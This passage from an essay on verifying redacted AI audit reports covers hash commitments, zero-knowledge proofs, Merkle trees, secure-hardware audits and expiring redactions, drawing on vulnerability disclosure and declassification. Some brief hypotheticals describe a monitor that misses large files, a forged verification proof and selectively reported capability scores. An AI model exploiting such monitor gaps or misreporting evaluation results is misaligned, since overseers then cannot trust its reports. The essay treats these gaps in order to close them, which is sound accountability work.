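The second label is more specific than the first, but most of the added detail helps the adversary. The third is much more useful to the reader and does not name the subject. Unlike "public safety," it also contains claims that could embarrass the company if they proved false.

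A vague label is safer when even knowing a finding's severity would help an attacker, for example if a weakness in a company's safeguards were severe, easy to find and still unrepaired. For the label to hide the severity, the company must use the same wording for minor problems too, just as an agency that refuses to confirm or deny having a record must also refuse when it has none.

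## Cryptographic checks on redacted reports

A reader who sees only a label over a redaction has to trust whoever wrote the label. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with a calculation anyone can repeat. In 2026, two companies tried this with security findings they did not want to publish in full. Anthropic published short codes computed from documents about unpatched software flaws, and Google published a proof that it had an improved design for a quantum attack.

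### The Mythos hashes

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published the hashes of 15 unreleased documents, each a report of a flaw or a working exploit.

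A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash. Once Anthropic releases one of the documents, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash Anthropic posted in April. If they match, Anthropic had that exact document when it posted the hash.

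Until a hashed document is published, outsiders can verify almost nothing about it. Carlini and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". They promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. A later copy of the post on Anthropic's website still listed all 15 hashes instead of links, but the post does not give the dates of the reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether any hash is overdue.

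Anthropic has revealed the findings behind some other hashes. In May it started a public ledger of flaws that its models had found in open-source software. The first version recorded 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 projects, according to Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes and more than 90 public vulnerability records for findings it had revealed, with the name of the software and the type of flaw.

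Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a revealed finding. The reader downloads the original document, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. The document includes the severity ratings that Claude and an outside security firm had given the flaw when Anthropic computed the hash. If the firm later changes its rating, the ledger shows both ratings. An AI auditor could use the same method to record its risk rating before the auditee sees the draft, so readers could later check whether the rating had changed.

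A hash does not show who found a flaw first. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, wrote in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that 27 findings had been revealed and that several seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else may have found those flaws independently. Garrity also noticed that the ledger omitted a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April. Anthropic had added it by November.

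Each entry's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can rely only on the date when somebody independent saw or copied the hash.

Someone could also publish many hashes and reveal only the flattering findings, just as a forecaster could hash ten different predictions and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash and by marking withdrawn entries. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the entry shows only a hash and a date, so readers can count such entries but can't learn what was in them.

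### Google's proof

In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum computer would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. This was about a twentieth of the previous estimate. Google wanted outsiders to be able to verify its claim immediately, without ever seeing the secret behind it.

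Google withheld the circuits behind its estimate of cryptocurrencies' vulnerability to quantum computers because these circuits, the sequences of operations that the computer would run, might help an attacker. But Babbush and Neven (2026) argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that alarming estimates published without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies and amount to an attack in themselves. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines as a way for one party to prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the proof itself.

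Google's proof worked as follows.

1. Google wrote a public program that reads a secret circuit and computes its hash.
2. The program uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs. Google could not pick easy inputs, because any change to the circuit would change all of them.
3. The program simulates the circuit on every input and counts its operations. It stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a count exceeds the stated limit.
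4. A proof system produces a short proof that the program ran to the end on a circuit with the published hash. Anyone can check this proof without the circuit.

A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The attack still works if a small share of the answers are wrong.

The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. For the smaller of Google's two circuits, it shows that this step needs at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations. The full attack repeats the step 28 times, with some table lookups each time. Readers can calculate the total themselves as 28 × (2.7 million + 3 × 2¹⁶), or about 81 million operations, which is within Google's published figure of 90 million. The proof does not cover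 the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about future hardware.

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a better proof. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how a researcher at the company used errors in Google's checking program to "prove" that he had a circuit needing none of the resource-intensive operations. The forgery passed Google's verification. Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits wrote that the errors did not affect Google's scientific claims. But for those two weeks, readers who trusted the proof were relying on software that nobody had examined closely enough. Trail of Bits could find the errors only because Google had published the program, so an auditor who uses such a proof should publish the checking program too.

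The secret lasted about two months. On June 1, Gidney congratulated the French researcher André Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) on publishing circuits with similar resource requirements. According to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), Schrottenloher's smallest circuit needed 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million of the resource-intensive operations. He had worked out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers.

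Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, now thinks the company should have published them. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that criminals can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details. The cryptography worked, since the proof revealed nothing about the circuit, but other researchers could see from the published resource requirements what they could achieve. A company that proves it has a much more efficient training method would face the same problem. Proving something about a redacted list of names would be much less risky, because nobody can rediscover the names through better research.

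Schrottenloher's circuits are also better evidence for Google's estimate than the proof was, because experts can read them.

A company can sometimes prove that a secret attack works without a zero-knowledge proof. If Anthropic and OpenAI can already use their undisclosed cryptography findings to break real keys, an outside cryptographer could create a new key and ask them to recover it. Google could not offer this test for its quantum attack because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it.

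### Commitments

Publishing a hash now and the text later is a simple form of what cryptographers call a commitment. The standard version adds a random value. Let *m* be the hidden text, *r* a long random number and H a hash function. The auditor computes

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

and publishes *c*, keeping *r* and *m* secret. To open the commitment, the auditor publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can compute H(*r*, *m*) and compare it with *c*.

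A good commitment *c* to a text *m* is hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing useful about *m*, and binding, meaning that the auditor cannot find a different text that gives the same *c*. The commitment always has the same length, so unlike a black bar, it does not show how much text is missing.

The random value matters when the hidden text is easy to guess. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The attack succeeded in ▇ of 50 attempts", and the auditor publishes the hash of the complete sentence without a random value. The hidden number must be between 0 and 50, so a reader can hash all 51 possible sentences in well under a second and see which one matches. If the auditor adds a random 256-bit value to the sentence before hashing it, the reader also has to guess that value, which has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

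The documents in Anthropic's ledger do not include a separate random value, judging from the company's list of fields. This is probably safe, because each document contains a long description, exact times and technical details that an outsider could hardly guess word for word. The same method would be unsafe for most redactions in an audit report, which often cover a number, a name or a short phrase in a visible sentence.

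A commitment would have been useful in the dispute over METR's report on Anthropic's research speed. METR could have published one on the day it gave Anthropic the unredacted text. If Anthropic had later shown British MPs a confidential copy, the MPs could have checked that it matched what METR wrote before Anthropic redacted anything. If METR had good reasons to correct the report before publication, it could have published a second commitment and explained the change.

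A cryptographic commitment doesn't force anyone to open it. If the company refuses to open it or loses *r*, *c* is useless. The auditor could prevent this by leaving *r* and the full text with a regulator as a sealed annex. The regulator could check on receipt that they match *c*.

### A hash tree for a redacted report

A reader cannot check a single commitment to a whole report without the complete text. A hash tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, lets readers check the visible parts of a report while other parts stay hidden.

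Suppose an auditor divides a report into eight passages, and the company will later redact the third and sixth. The auditor chooses a separate random value for each passage and computes the hashes in this table.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| One per passage | A1 = H(*r*1, passage 1), A2 = H(*r*2, passage 2), and so on up to A8 |
| One per pair | B1 = H(A1, A2), B2 = H(A3, A4), B3 = H(A5, A6), B4 = H(A7, A8) |
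| One per half | C1 = H(B1, B2), C2 = H(B3, B4) |
| Root | R = H(C1, C2) |

The auditor publishes only the root, R, before the company redacts anything. Later, a reader wants to check passage 4, which comes straight after a redaction. The company supplies the passage, its random value *r*4 and the hashes A3, B1 and C2. The reader then does the following.

1. Compute A4 from passage 4 and *r*4.
2. Combine A3 with A4 to get B2.
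3. Combine B1 with B2 to get C1.
4. Combine C1 with C2 to get the root, and compare it with R.

If the result equals R, passage 4 is exactly as the auditor wrote it and in its original place. If the company had softened a single word, the result would be different.

The reader now has A3, the hash of redacted passage 3, but not *r*3, the random value included in that hash. If the hash did not include a random value, anyone could hash likely versions of the passage until one matched, so every passage needs its own random value.

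Doubling the number of passages in a report adds only one hash to the check. A report with eight passages needs three hashes (8 = 2³), and one with 1,024 passages needs ten (1,024 = 2¹⁰). At 32 bytes each, those ten hashes take up 320 bytes.

Someone who has the whole redacted report can check it all at once by rebuilding the tree from the six visible passages, their random values, and the hashes A3 and A6 for the redacted passages. The company cannot hide that a passage is missing, because every position in the tree needs either a text or a hash. The auditor should publish the number of passages along with the root, so that the company cannot present two missing passages as one.

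The auditor has to divide the report into passages before anyone knows exactly what the company will redact. If each passage is a page, hiding one number means hiding the whole page. If each passage is a single word, the hash tree reveals how many words are missing, which can make a name easier to guess. For most reports, making each sentence a passage is probably a good compromise, with important figures in passages of their own.

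### Redactable signatures

Readers also need to know that the root came from the auditor, which they can check with a digital signature. The auditor signs a text with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But an ordinary signature on a full report stops being valid once the company removes a word, so the auditor would have to sign the redacted version separately. Readers would then have to trust that the auditor had compared the two versions.

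Ron Steinfeld, Laurence Bull and Yuliang Zheng (2001) and Robert Johnson and three colleagues (2002) proposed redactable signatures, which stay valid after somebody removes permitted parts of the text. The easiest way to build one today is for the auditor to sign the root of a hash tree in which each passage is hashed with a random value. Anyone with the full report can then redact a passage by replacing it and its random value with their combined hash. Readers rebuild the root and check the auditor's signature on it.

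In the basic version, the company could remove any passage it liked. It might cut the auditor's main criticism, keep the praise and still present a valid signature. Steinfeld and his co-authors therefore let the signer set rules about which parts others may extract. An AI auditor could sign a list of rules along with the root, for example:

- The company may not remove the risk rating, the redaction log or the auditor's statement about the redactions.
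- It may remove the details of successful attacks.
- It may publish the safeguards' success rates only together with the paragraph on how they failed.

The reader's software would reject a version that broke these rules. It could not judge whether a permitted redaction was reasonable.

Some later schemes also hide whether anything has been removed. This suits a patient who wants to share part of a medical record without revealing that there is more. In an audit report, the signature would still be valid, but readers couldn't see that text had been removed, so auditors should use a scheme that leaves the gaps visible.

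Millions of people can already use a similar technique in digital identity documents. Under an international standard for mobile driving licences, the licensing authority signs a list of hashes, one for each piece of information, each made with its own random value. The holder can then prove to a barman that they are over 18 without showing their address. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a more general format, SD-JWT. Both use a flat signed list instead of a tree, which is simpler and works well if there are not too many items.

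An auditor could probably use the existing SD-JWT format for a report of a few hundred passages. The format lets the signer decide which items the holder may withhold. It also lets the signer add decoy hashes to hide the number of withheld items, but an auditor should not use this option.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, it could have signed the root of the version it read. Readers could then have confirmed for themselves that Anthropic had marked every gap and left the visible text unchanged, instead of relying on METR's word.

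### Zero-knowledge proofs of AI tests

Commitments and signatures protect the text of a report, but an AI auditor might also want to prove how a result came about. Suppose a developer tests its model with secret questions and announces a score. Readers cannot tell whether it tested the model it sells or a weaker one. The developer could commit to the model's weights and the questions, then prove in zero knowledge that a published program scored that model's answers at 62%. If it also proved that its public service runs on the same weights, customers would know the score applied to the model they use.

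The time needed to prove what a language model computed has fallen quickly. A 2024 system, zkLLM, could generate a proof for one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) in under 15 minutes.

| Work | Largest model | Reported cost | Keeps weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
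| *zkLLMPoT* (2026), on proofs of training | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, after roughly half an hour to commit to the weights | Yes |
| Sable, in Solberg (2026), in *Sable* | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve, as described by Solberg | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

A token is a word or part of a word. The rows are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. Small networks are still common in this research. *NanoZK* (2026) reports proofs of under 4 kilobytes for each component of a network, whatever its size, but its largest networks are far smaller than commercial ones.

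Based on Solberg's figures, cost no longer appears to be the main obstacle for a short test on a medium-sized model. He puts the price of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. If an auditor asked 600 questions, each totaling 4,096 tokens with its answer, the proofs would take about 15 hours on one graphics processor and cost $38. Checking them would take another three hours on one processor core. The proofs would fill about 80 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but manageable. A test in which the model works for hours as an agent would be much harder, since Sable handles at most 16,384 tokens at a time.

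Secrecy is a bigger problem. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, and it does not check the random sampling used to generate text. Each commitment also supports only a limited number of batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit but requires about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or almost 13 terabytes for a model with 401 billion parameters.

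The model in the proof also differs from the model in use. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and tiny differences in rounding can change a word and everything after it. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on one model, the two versions assigned the highest probability to the same next token only 86.3% of the time. On two other models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. An auditor could accept a difference of that size on a general benchmark, but it might matter if a result were close to a safety threshold.

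*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster method, in which the company commits to every intermediate value and opens only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But the company has to reveal the weights on that path, and a spot check is weaker evidence than a proof of the whole computation.

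In redacted reports, cryptographic proofs may be most practical for small calculations rather than whole model runs. METR used private numbers to calculate that one indicator of Anthropic's research speed implied a factor of 1.97. METR could have committed to those numbers and proved that a published formula produced 1.97 from them. The calculation is tiny compared with running a language model, and general-purpose tools like the one Google used can handle it. Readers would no longer have to trust METR's arithmetic, though they would still have to trust that Anthropic had supplied genuine numbers.

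### Audits inside secure hardware

Using secure hardware takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the reader has to trust the chip's maker. Some processors can run a program in a protected area with encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program it is running. Anyone who has the program can hash it and confirm that the chip ran that version.

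*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to use this for AI safety tests. The developer loads its model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the test program and the questions. The hardware runs the test, signs the result and publishes it to a public registry. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train its next model on them. A prototype that ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that the method works, but not how well it would scale to the largest models.

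The manufacturer's security guarantees for the H100, a widely used AI chip, exclude sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An ordinary cloud customer rarely has to worry about these, but a developer that runs the audit in its own data centre has physical access to the chips, skilled engineers and a reason to want a good result. A machine that neither the developer nor the auditor controls would be safer.

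Attestation also shows only which program ran. If the program contains a mistake, the chip will sign the wrong answer, much as Google's verification accepted the forged proof. Outsiders therefore need to be able to read the test program, so an auditor who wants to keep the questions secret should store them separately.

For now, secure hardware is the more realistic choice for a large closed model, because it can run the model almost as usual and doesn't need a whole-number version of it. A zero-knowledge proof is better when readers have reason to distrust everyone who could touch the machine.

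### When every check passes

A report can pass all these checks and still mislead its readers. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen. The model scores 20% with simple prompts and 55% with better ones. Under pressure from the company, the auditor reports only the 20% and concludes that the risk is low. The company redacts the description of the prompts as a trade secret. The published text matches the auditor's commitment, the signature is valid, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the model scored 20%.

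An auditor can make a dropped test harder to hide by publishing a signed list of planned tests before testing begins, with a cryptographic commitment in place of any sensitive description. If a test were dropped, its entry would have no result. When Anthropic dropped METR's check of how the company divided its computing power, readers learned of it only because METR told them. A published list would have shown the gap even if METR had stayed silent. The list would not reveal a test that someone thought of partway through the audit and ran privately.

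A cryptographic commitment does not make a weak test any stronger. To discover the weakness, another evaluator would have to repeat the work with better prompts, or at least read the description that was redacted and see how simple the original prompts were. Someone also has to judge whether competitors would gain anything from that description. Both judgments require a human reader with access to the full text, as METR had for Anthropic's risk reports.

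Cryptography can still protect that reader's statement from misuse. If METR quotes the hash tree root of the version it read, the company cannot show a regulator a different version and claim that METR approved it. METR would only have to compute one hash tree and add a line to its review.

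## Redactions that expire

A cryptographic commitment locks in the text of a redacted passage but doesn't require anyone to reveal it. A rule that ends secrecy on a set date would require disclosure, and it suits the many secrets that matter less with age. American officials have worked under such a rule for classified documents since the 1990s, and security researchers use much shorter deadlines for software flaws. Confidentiality claims about chemicals now expire after ten years.

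### Dates set at the outset

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) governs secrecy on national security grounds. When officials classify information, they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and must choose a date or event for the information's release. If they can't settle on an earlier date, they must set the release ten years out, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to spare an agency embarrassment.

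Records of permanent historical value also become declassified no later than December 31 of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. For records from September 2001, that deadline is December 31, 2026.

An agency head can exempt specific information in nine categories, which include intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction and current weaknesses in infrastructure. The agency must notify the classification appeals panel at least a year ahead, explain why the information should stay classified longer, and propose a new date or a "specific and independently verifiable event" for its release. The next deadlines come at 50 and 75 years. Only the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction have a standing exemption at 50 years.

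The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, lists the organisations that may use these exemptions. In August 2026, the list had 32 organisations that could exempt information at 25 years and seven that could do so at 75, among them the CIA, the NSA and the US Mint (ISOO, 2026).

When a record contains a second agency's information, the National Declassification Center can refer it to that agency. If the agency does not decide within a year, it can no longer claim that the information should stay secret. Delay therefore makes release more likely, unlike at the EPA, where a chemical company's information stays secret while the agency is late.

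### How automatic the deadline is

The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO issued new instructions under it. White House staff had led a review of classification policy since 2022, but by the end of 2024 the review had produced no new policy.

A 1995 order had already promised automatic declassification, but agencies repeatedly won postponements. Shortly before Obama signed his order, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complained in *New Executive Order Aims to Avoid Declass Deadline* that officials could extend "binding" deadlines more or less at will. The new center inherited a backlog of 400 million pages to clear by December 2013. After 18 months it had finished less than 5%, according to FAS's *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. The center released 92% of the pages it reviewed, so most of the backlog was probably harmless.

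Agencies across the government reviewed about 102 million pages in fiscal 2016 and declassified 44 million of them, or 43%, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). The 92% and 43% figures cover different records, so the drop does not show that agencies became stricter.

Staffing explains part of the delay. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists the equivalent of 483 full-time employees working on automatic, systematic and ad hoc declassification. Each would have to review about 850 pages every working day to match the total agencies reviewed in 2016. Inspectors also found errors, including wrong expiry dates, in 34% of the 161 classified documents they sampled at five agencies. A deadline cannot work if the document carries the wrong date, though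 most of the errors concerned other markings and the sample is small.

The appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline, and the panel may now send such cases back to the agency.

Even declassified papers may not be public. The center's list for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, in the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*, includes position papers of the US mission to the United Nations from 1962 to 1973. The list carries a warning that the records on it may still need review under freedom-of-information law. The order can end a document's classified status overnight, but the institutions that kept it secret still have to do most of the work of finding it, checking it and making it available.

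### Ninety days for a software flaw

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it privately sends the details to the company or project responsible for the software, which then has 90 days to fix the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a policy last updated in July 2025, explains the possible outcomes.

- The vendor releases a fix within 90 days. Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.
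- The vendor needs slightly longer and commits to a fix within 14 more days. Project Zero waits, but still publishes by day 120.
- The vendor has no fix coming. Project Zero publishes on day 90.
- The vendor says it will not fix the flaw. Project Zero publishes at once.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the timing. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 29, 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them before publication. Of the 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Google has granted longer exceptions in only ten cases. One, for the Spectre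 and Meltdown flaws in processors, took 216 days.

These figures don't prove that the deadline caused the improvement, because the whole industry was getting faster at security updates. Better evidence comes from Project Zero, which compared reports about the same product over seven years and found that one vendor's response had become 40% faster.

Vendors have objected that a fixed date ignores their circumstances. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a 2015 dispute between Google and Microsoft over Google's rigid enforcement of its deadline. Project Zero says it added the 14-day extension after feedback from vendors, one of which had a monthly update due two days after a deadline.

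A more basic objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Project Zero answers that a typical report covers only one of several flaws an attack needs, and that an attacker who could supply the rest could usually have succeeded without the report. It also says it publishes only a handful of unfixed flaws. Both points are reasonable for Project Zero's work, but the first would fail for a flaw that anyone could exploit from a one-sentence description, and the second would fail for a rule that exposed hundreds of unfixed flaws at once.

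### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced a trial in July 2025 in which the team tells the public about each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Many flaws are in components, such as a chip's driver, that other companies build into their phones, and those companies can now see that a fix is coming and ask for it. Willis conceded that vendors whose software nobody else builds on would get "unwelcome noise and attention" without this benefit.

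The notices also let outsiders check who meets the deadline. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median of 42 days to a fix. Only three had taken more than 90 days. Another six were still open past their deadline, five of them about Google's own Pixel and Android products. The oldest two had been open for 231 days.

In a comment under *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), Ian McKellar argued that Google is not neutral, since it gains when competitors' products look unsafe, and that it must hold itself to the same standard. The tracker partly addresses his concern, because Google's own team uses it to publish evidence that Google has not met that standard.

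A rule that releases redacted text after an event works only if someone can observe the event. The release of a fix is easy to observe, but the moment when users are safe often isn't. Project Zero lists the first date a user's device received protection as "unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

An audit report could carry the same kind of notice. A redaction log already shows that something is missing, and another column could give the date when readers will be able to see it.

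### Flaws found in bulk

Anyone who sets a 90-day deadline assumes that the vendor can fix flaws about as fast as they arrive. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that Anthropic is still working out how to handle the "pace and scale" of discovery by AI. By November 2, 2026, according to its dashboard, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws.

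Many of these reports were too recent for a patch. But Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by May, more than 90 days earlier. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that first group, 967 of them, about 61%, had no known patch five months later. The number could be lower if maintainers had patched some flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, strictly enforcing a 90-day deadline could have exposed hundreds of unfixed flaws in software that volunteers often maintain. Project Zero had published 95 unfixed flaws in its whole history.

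Anthropic seems to have withheld findings instead. In June VulnCheck counted ten that Anthropic had not revealed after 90 days, and another 168 that would pass that mark within a month. It also thought Anthropic's policy was contradictory about when details become public. Withholding findings may well protect users, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the publisher can let it pass without saying so.

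The developers have also tried to speed up the repairs. Anthropic prioritizes the most severe flaws and has outside firms check reports before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws found by AI agents as well as by people. In June 2026, OpenAI started a scheme with Trail of Bits, described in *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which engineers review the AI's findings and help write the patches.

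Open-source developers disagree about whether a private period still makes sense. In a mailing-list debate that May, ROI AI (2026), a firm that reports such flaws, called immediate publication absurd because it helps attackers and pressures maintainers. A commenter on Schneier's post had the opposite worry, arguing that AI can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that even 90 days may be too long.

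ROI AI also complained that the OpenStack project had published a serious flaw that ROI AI had reported, and wrote that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. An AI company might react the same way if an auditor announced an expiry date after seeing the evidence, so the two should agree on the dates before the audit begins. They can still loosen the terms later, as Anthropic did for the organisations that had early access to its Mythos model (The Next Web, *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*).

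### Matching the expiry to the ground

The three main grounds for withholding text from an AI audit weaken at different rates. A security weakness is sensitive mainly until the company repairs it, so the withheld text should be published once the repair is made. Some delay after the repair is sensible if other companies use the same software and have not yet updated it.

A training method loses its commercial value as competitors catch up, but outsiders can't see when that happens, so the company could always say it hadn't happened yet. A fixed expiry date is cruder but avoids that argument. The redaction should probably last months rather than decades, since an outside researcher published circuits comparable to Google's secret quantum circuits after about two months.

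Hazardous biological details may never become safe to publish. A correct answer about growing a pathogen stays correct after the company has retired the model that gave it. Executive Order 13526 similarly exempts the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from automatic declassification, even at 50 years. But the risk of publishing can fall if a good vaccine arrives or the same details appear in a textbook, so someone should review these redactions from time to time.

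Suppose an audit report published on March 1, 2027 contains the three passages invented at the start: the order of training data that halved a company's costs, the monitoring software that skips large files, and the model's answer about a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The log could list these expiry terms for them.

| Hidden passage | Type of expiry | When the auditor publishes it | If nobody acts |
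|---|---|---|---|
| How to avoid the monitoring software | Event | 30 days after the auditor confirms the repair | On May 30, 2027, the auditor announces that a weakness remains unrepaired |
| Order of the training data | Fixed | September 1, 2028 | The auditor publishes the passage |
| Answer about the pathogen | Reviewable | Only if a government biosecurity institute agrees | The passage stays hidden, and the auditor announces that the review due on March 1, 2029 did not happen |

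If the company finishes the repair on time and the auditor confirms it on May 1, readers see the first passage on May 31. They can then judge whether the auditor was right to call the monitoring adequate in March.

If the repair is late, the auditor should announce that the weakness remains but keep the method redacted, rather than publish it anyway as Project Zero does. Anyone can split a task into large files, so a reader who knew the method would need no further skill to exploit the flaw. The announcement is enough to embarrass the company without helping an attacker much. It also stops the company from keeping the passage secret simply by never making the repair.

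The fixed date works only if the auditor holds the text and has a contractual right to publish it. Project Zero can keep to its deadlines because it wrote the reports and needs nobody's permission. METR was in a weaker position in November 2026, when Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. A redaction made on that ground doesn't expire on its own, because the passage stays non-public until somebody publishes it. California's law requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but sets no date for publishing it. After that, a developer could delete the text without the public ever having read it.

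### Whether late disclosure is worth having

One objection to expiry dates is that AI moves too fast for them to matter. This is correct for decisions about a particular release, since a reader in September 2028 could not use the old passage to decide whether to trust the company's latest model. An expiry date is therefore no substitute for an attestation on the day of publication.

Late disclosure can still show which attesters deserve trust. In the worked example near the start, 7% of the redactions that a strict attester called immaterial were adverse, compared with 36% for a lenient one. Suppose ten such redactions expire and none turns out to be adverse. The chance of this is about 47% with the strict attester and 1.2% with the lenient one. A reader who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would be about 97% sure that the attester was strict. The same evaluators review one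 model after another, so evidence from an old report helps readers judge the next one.

Expiry also reduces what a company gains by hiding something. In the earlier calculation, hiding an embarrassing failure was worth $100,000, and only a penalty above $280,000 would deter the company. Suppose the benefit builds up evenly over five years but the redaction expires after one. Hiding the failure is then worth only $20,000, and readers eventually find out what the company did. A loss of reputation worth about $13,300 at that point would deter the company without a fine.

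That result depends on the benefit arriving slowly. If the company wants to hide the failure only until it sells shares to the public, it might collect 90% of the benefit in the first year, and the loss of reputation would have to exceed $83,000 to deter it. Readers may also have stopped paying attention by the time the passage appears, and the managers who hid it may have left. Expiry dates therefore deter companies most when they come soon.

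But people can care about secrets for a long time. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) gives priority to two sets of records from the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001: a summary of intelligence briefings given to the president, and the transcripts of 17 interviews. The board, which exists to promote public access, argues that keeping the records secret for more than two decades, against the commission's own wishes, damages accountability and public trust. This argument has little to do with preventing another attack. Similarly, if an AI system caused a disaster, people would want to know what its auditors had seen beforehand and what the company had removed, even if nobody had used the model for years.
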